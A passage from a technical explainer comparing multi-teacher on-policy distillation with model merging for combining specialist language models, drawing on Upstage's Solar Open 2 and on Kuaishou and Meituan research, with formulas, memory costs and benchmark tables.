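3. Run the teacher over the student's answer to get the teacher's probabilities for the next token at every position.
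4. Update the student to bring its own probabilities closer to the teacher's.

If $k(x)$ is the teacher for prompt $x$, a typical loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_{k(x)}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)\right].$$

Suppose the student gives "Sure" and "Sorry" a probability of 0.5 each, and the teacher gives them 0.1 and 0.9. The divergence at that position is 0.51. If an update moves the student's probabilities to 0.2 and 0.8, the divergence falls to 0.04. Reinforcement learning usually provides one reward for a whole answer, but distillation corrects the student at every token.

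Developers could instead train the student on answers that the teachers write. This avoids generating new text throughout training, but the student would then train only on good partial answers. At serving time it has to continue from its own mistakes, which this training would not cover. When the student writes the training answers, the teacher's guidance applies to the partial answers the student actually produces, including those with mistakes.

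Upstage lists two differences between its version and earlier ones from DeepSeek, NVIDIA and Xiaomi. It computes the divergence exactly over all 196,608 tokens in the vocabulary, which is less noisy than estimating it from the one token the student picked. It also leaves out any reward for correct answers. GRPO needs a group of answers to each prompt so that it can compare their rewards, but without rewards one answer is enough. The same amount of generated text therefore covers 16 times as many prompts as it would with groups of 16. Upstage acknowledges that leaving out the reward also removes the student's best chance of surpassing its teachers.

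Many developers seem to have adopted the method in 2026. *Branch and Consolidate* (Liang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) lists Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash, DeepSeek-V4, NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra and Kimi K3 among the models built with it. The largest version of DeepSeek-V4 has 1.6 trillion parameters. For Nemotron 3 Ultra, NVIDIA also used an earlier checkpoint of the student as a teacher in areas that no specialist covers.

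### What the teachers add to the bill

Upstage had to solve four problems to run twelve teachers of 250 billion parameters each:

- Sharing processors between the student and the teachers would have made training wait while the teachers ran. Upstage gave the teachers their own servers, which removed nearly all of the delay but required more hardware.
- Storing the teacher's score for every possible token takes about 26 GB for one small batch, the equivalent of about 33,000 positions. Upstage sends the 4,096 numbers from just before the teacher's output layer instead, which takes up 48 times less space. The student's processors then rebuild the scores for 1,024 positions at a time.
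- Sending results between servers takes time. Each teacher stores its results so that no answer needs a second pass, and sends each processor only the part of the text it is working on.
- Twelve teachers don't fit in GPU memory together. One stays on the GPUs while ordinary memory holds copies of all twelve, and the system groups prompts by teacher so that it rarely has to swap.

At 2 bytes per weight for a frozen model and 16 for one in training, these are the approximate requirements:

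| | Type of memory | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Student in training | GPU | 4 TB |
| Teacher in use | GPU | 0.5 TB |
| Copies of twelve teachers | ordinary | 6 TB |
| Averaging the same twelve models, one tensor at a time | ordinary | under 50 GB |

The student's 4 TB is not specific to distillation, because joint training would need it too. Distillation adds the other 6.5 TB.

The teachers add less to the computation. By the earlier estimates, the teacher's pass adds two operations per weight to the student's eight, or 25%. Each answer has only one teacher, so this share is the same for two teachers as for twelve. However, more specialists require more prompts. Liang and colleagues, who have extended their method to dozens of specialists, say that training long enough for the slowest ones then requires a lot of compute.

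Distillation takes longer than merging, and most of the extra time goes into generating answers. In the controlled comparisons with verifiable rewards described earlier, distillation added 9% to 19% to the GPU-hours for the source models.

Upstage compares the finished model with other developers' models rather than with its own specialists or a merge of them, so its scores don't measure how much the extra resources improved the model. Smaller experiments give a better idea of the benefit.

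### When plain averaging isn't enough

Liang and colleagues at the video company Kuaishou tested both approaches on source models that had moved far from their shared starting point, a version of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This mixture-of-experts model can also process images and video. They trained six source models from it, each with large-scale supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning. The domains were instruction following, perception, agentic business tasks, business understanding, general reasoning and a specialised kind of reasoning.

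They also ran an open experiment with public data on a version of Qwen3-4B. It had five source models: medicine, law and tool use, which they trained with supervised fine-tuning, and finance and instruction following, which they trained with reinforcement learning. In both experiments, they measured the share of the source models' average gain that the combined model kept:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\bar S_{\text{combined}} - \bar S_{\text{start}}}{\bar S_{\text{source}} - \bar S_{\text{start}}}.$$

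| | Kuaishou: average score | Kuaishou: recovery | Open: average score | Open: recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 70.10 | 0% | 44.1 | 0% |
| Plain averaging | 70.96 | 24.1% | 51.1 | 26.1% |
| TIES | 71.61 | 42.3% | – | – |
| Basic MOPD | 71.17 | 30.0% | 63.2 | 71.0% |
| IM-MOPD | 72.95 | 79.8% | 69.5 | 94.1% |
| Liang and colleagues, first stage | 73.36 | 91.3% | 69.9 | 95.7% |
| Liang and colleagues, both stages | 73.57 | 97.0% | 70.4 | 97.5% |
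| Source models, each on its own domain | 73.67 | 100% | 71.0 | 100% |

Plain averaging did badly in both experiments, partly because each source model had little weight. The Kuaishou average combined six source models with the starting model, so each source model contributed a seventh of its change. In the quadratic example from the last section, an objective then keeps $1 - (1 - 1/7)^2$ of its gain, or 27%. With five source models and a starting model, it keeps 31%. Both figures are close to the measured recovery.

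The averages hide large differences between tasks. In the open experiment, averaging kept 62% of the gain in finance but only 8% in tool use, where the starting model scored 5.3, the merge 10.5 and the source model 66.7. On Kuaishou's general reasoning tests, the merge scored below the starting model. When Liang and colleagues moved the starting model gradually towards each source model, scores on general reasoning and agentic tasks improved little, or got worse, until the weights were close to those of the source model, so no small mixing weight would have worked for these tasks.

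Basic MOPD recovered only 30.0% of the gain in the Kuaishou experiment, less than TIES did. A student model has difficulty learning from a teacher when the two models' most likely tokens differ. Liang and colleagues measure this difference by comparing each model's 32 most likely tokens. In the Kuaishou experiment, the student and the general reasoning teacher shared 68.8% of these tokens at the start of training.

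### Merging first and distilling afterwards

Liang and colleagues use merging to bring the student closer to its teachers before distillation. Their method has two stages. The first combines four ideas:

- The student starts as the plain average of the starting model and all the source models. In the Kuaishou experiment, this raised the share of common tokens by between 2.5 and 6.5 percentage points.
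- Most of the training prompts are ones that a source model answers correctly and the starting model doesn't. Prompts that the student gets wrong come back later.
- Each teacher has equal weight in the loss, however long its answers are. The student's general reasoning answers averaged 5,500 tokens and its perception answers 1,100, so a plain average over tokens would give general reasoning five times the weight for the same number of prompts.
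- A frozen copy of the merged model serves as an additional teacher, which stops the student from drifting too far.

The second stage targets domains where the student still lags behind the source models. The developer averages the student with the source models for those domains, then runs a short second round of distillation. The student from the first stage is the teacher for domains that the new merge hasn't disturbed. In the Kuaishou experiment, only general reasoning lagged, and ten updates raised it from 96.9% of the source model's score to 99.6%. The first stage took 550 GPU-hours and the second took 35, excluding the training of the source models.

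The lead over IM-MOPD, an earlier method that also starts from a merge, is 97.0% to 79.8% in recovery but only about 0.6 points in average score, because the Kuaishou source models averaged only 3.57 points higher than the starting model. Most of the second stage's improvement comes from one mathematics benchmark, where the score rose from 73.25 to 82.60. The results in four of the six domains come entirely from internal tests that Kuaishou doesn't disclose.

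Some of the Kuaishou figures also need checking. Task arithmetic scores 0.46 or 0.47 points higher than plain averaging in all six domains, and six separate groups of tests would be very unlikely to show such similar gains. Two of the variants that Liang and colleagues trained, one with randomly chosen prompts and one with a cruder loss, have identical scores to two decimal places in four of the six domains. Two other variants, one with larger batches and one with a stronger frozen teacher, also have identical scores in four domains. Separate training runs would not normally produce so many identical scores.

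The open experiment is better evidence because anyone can repeat it. In it, the source models improved on the starting model by 27 points. Plain averaging kept about a quarter of that gain, while distillation kept most of it. Starting from a merge also seems to help. IM-MOPD recovered 94.1%, compared with 71.0% for basic MOPD, although it also adjusts each teacher's influence during training. Liang and colleagues' method added less than a point to IM-MOPD's average score.

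### Merging as an approximation to distillation

Liu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *A Fisher-Geometric View of Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation*, argue that merging and distillation pursue the same objective. Several of them work on Meituan's LongCat team. Their argument has three steps:

1. If the student has the same weights as a source model, their predictions are identical and the divergence between them is zero.
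2. A divergence can't be negative, so this point is a minimum and the gradient there is zero. Close to it, the divergence is therefore roughly quadratic in the difference between the weights.
3. The matrix in the quadratic is the source model's Fisher matrix $F_i$, which measures how strongly each change in the weights affects its predictions.

If a share $p_i$ of the prompts goes to source model $i$, the distillation objective is approximately

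$$J(\theta) \approx \frac{1}{2}\sum_i p_i\,(\theta-\theta_i)^\top F_i\,(\theta-\theta_i),$$

and the weights that minimise it are

$$\theta^* = \Big(\sum_i p_i F_i\Big)^{-1}\sum_i p_i F_i\,\theta_i.$$

This is Fisher merging. The version described earlier, which gives each weight its own importance, keeps only the diagonal of $F_i$. Suppose a weight is 0 in one source model and 1 in another, the Fisher values are 9 and 1 respectively, and each model gets half of the prompts. The formula sets the merged weight to 0.1, where the approximate loss is 0.225, compared with 0.625 at the plain average of 0.5.

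The full matrix for a 3-billion-parameter model has about $9 \times 10^{18}$ entries, so nobody can compute this merge directly. Liu and colleagues consider only task-arithmetic merges, which leaves one mixing weight $\lambda_i$ per source model. For small changes in the weights, they show that

$$\log\frac{\pi_{\text{merged}}(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y|x)} \approx \sum_i \lambda_i \log\frac{\pi_i(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y|x)}.$$

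When the mixing weights add up to one, the right-hand side is the mixture that multi-objective decoding (MOD) produces by running every source model at each token. A merge approximates that mixture with a single model.

The formula can also set the mixing weights without labelled answers. Liu and colleagues had the source models write 6,144 answers, computed their log-ratios, and solved for the mixing weights that minimise the largest error in any domain. This took less than 2 GPU-hours. The table shows average benchmark scores for SmolLM3-3B with source models for mathematics, code and instruction following, and for Qwen3-4B with source models for mathematics and code.

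| | SmolLM3-3B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-4B, source models trained longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task arithmetic, every mixing weight 1 | 31.31 | 50.59 | 56.29 |
| Merge with calculated mixing weights | 32.52 | 53.34 | 57.35 |
| Multi-teacher distillation | 30.93 | 52.46 | 56.26 |
| ExOPD, a stronger form of distillation | – | 53.79 | 57.57 |

The merge beat ordinary distillation in all three cases and came within half a point of ExOPD. On SmolLM3-3B, distillation had taken 144 GPU-hours. The calculation of the mixing weights may matter less than these results suggest, though. On SmolLM3-3B, giving all three source models a mixing weight of 0.626 scored 31.96, only about half a point less. For the Qwen3-4B models with longer training, the calculated weights were 0.511 and 0.505, so a developer could have skipped the calculation and taken a plain average of the two models. (The paper lists a score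 of only 41.72 for an equal-weight average of this pair. That makes sense only if the average also included the base model.)

### Where the approximation fails

The proof requires the source models to share a region where the divergence is smooth, and the approximation's error grows with the cube of the distance between the merged model and the source models. Liu and colleagues tested a related approximation, the formula for log-ratios. With mixing weights of 0.75 for all three SmolLM3-3B source models, the formula explained 93.5% of the variation in the merged model's log-ratios. It explained only 55.7% with mixing weights of 1.5, and the average score fell to 22.48.

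Kuaishou's general reasoning model is probably outside the region where the quadratic approximation works. If the loss were quadratic, the first steps from the starting model towards the source model would bring the largest improvement. But Liang and colleagues found little or no improvement until the weights were close to the source model's. This evidence is about test scores rather than divergence, but developers care more about the scores.

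Even where the approximation holds, the theorem doesn't cover the merge that Liu and colleagues used. The theorem gives the best point among all possible weights when the values of $p_i$ are known. Their merge is restricted to combinations of the task vectors and minimises the worst error instead of the average. They acknowledge that the gradient of the distillation objective needn't be zero at the merged weights, so further distillation could still reduce the loss.

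When Liu and colleagues continued distilling the merged SmolLM3-3B model on all three domains, its average score fell from 32.52 to 30.54 after 50 steps. Training with four other objectives also left the model scoring below the original merge. Adding a penalty for drifting away from the merged model didn't prevent the decline.

Instead, they recommend training a separate copy of the merged model only on the domains with the largest remaining errors, then adding back a fraction of the change. This raised the SmolLM3-3B average to 33.03. The copy had trained on mathematics, but the mathematics score rose by only 0.07 points, while code rose by 0.54 and instruction following by 0.92. Doubling the fraction lowered the average to 32.01, and doubling it again raised the average to 32.32. The scores are so erratic that an improvement of half a point could easily be chance. On Qwen3-4B, the same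 method raised the average from 53.34 to 54.14.

The two groups therefore disagree about whether to distil after merging, most likely because their merges left different amounts of room for improvement. Liu and colleagues merged models trained with reinforcement learning, which tends to change the weights less than supervised fine-tuning, and their merge already beat a distilled student. Liang and colleagues started from a merge that had kept only about a quarter of the gain. They also chose prompts that the starting model couldn't answer, while Liu and colleagues trained on ordinary prompts, including many from domains where the merge had little room to improve.

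The earlier comparisons and the companies' choices both fit this explanation. In the experiments by Wu and colleagues and in *To Mix or To Merge*, all the source models were trained with reinforcement learning, and merging scored within about half a point of distillation on average. Meituan also trained its source models with reinforcement learning, starting from one checkpoint, and merged them. Upstage gave each specialist its own supervised fine-tuning first and then distilled them. Two companies are too few to establish a rule, but a developer can test a merge in a few GPU-hours before running distillation.

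### Capabilities and conflicting preferences

Most of these cases combine capabilities. Meituan merged source models for science, coding and agentic tasks, and left safety and human preferences to the general reinforcement learning that followed. Neither Liang and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues included a harmlessness objective in their experiments.

Solar Open 2 comes closest to combining conflicting preferences. Four of its twelve specialists cover instruction following, human preference, safety and abstention (declining to answer when the model doesn't know). But each prompt has only one teacher, so distillation doesn't balance the specialists against one another on any single prompt. If the developer sends questions about dangerous doses of a medicine to the human preference teacher, the student learns to give a full answer, whereas the safety teacher might teach it to give a more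 guarded one. The developer settles the conflict by choosing which teacher gets each prompt. To make the model more cautious later, they would have to reassign the prompts and distil again, or train it further in some other way.

A rewarded soup, by contrast, can blend two source models' behaviour on a single prompt, which can improve or worsen the response. None of the systems above is a test of whether this blending works in models with hundreds of billions of parameters when the objectives conflict.

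Upstage's alignment tests don't settle the question either. In a blind comparison on 835 turns of Korean conversation, judges preferred Solar Open 2 on 44.1% of turns and DeepSeek-V4-Flash on 26.6%. Solar's widest leads were in alignment, honesty and safety, which Upstage attributes to its model's knowledge of Korean norms, such as which requests count as harmful in Korea. According to Liang and colleagues, DeepSeek also used distillation to combine its specialists, so the comparison provides little evidence about the method.

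These examples come mainly from companies that release their models' weights and describe how they trained them. Companies that keep their models closed have less reason to describe how they combine specialist models. If one of them doesn't mention merging, that isn't evidence that it merges models or that it tried merging and gave it up.
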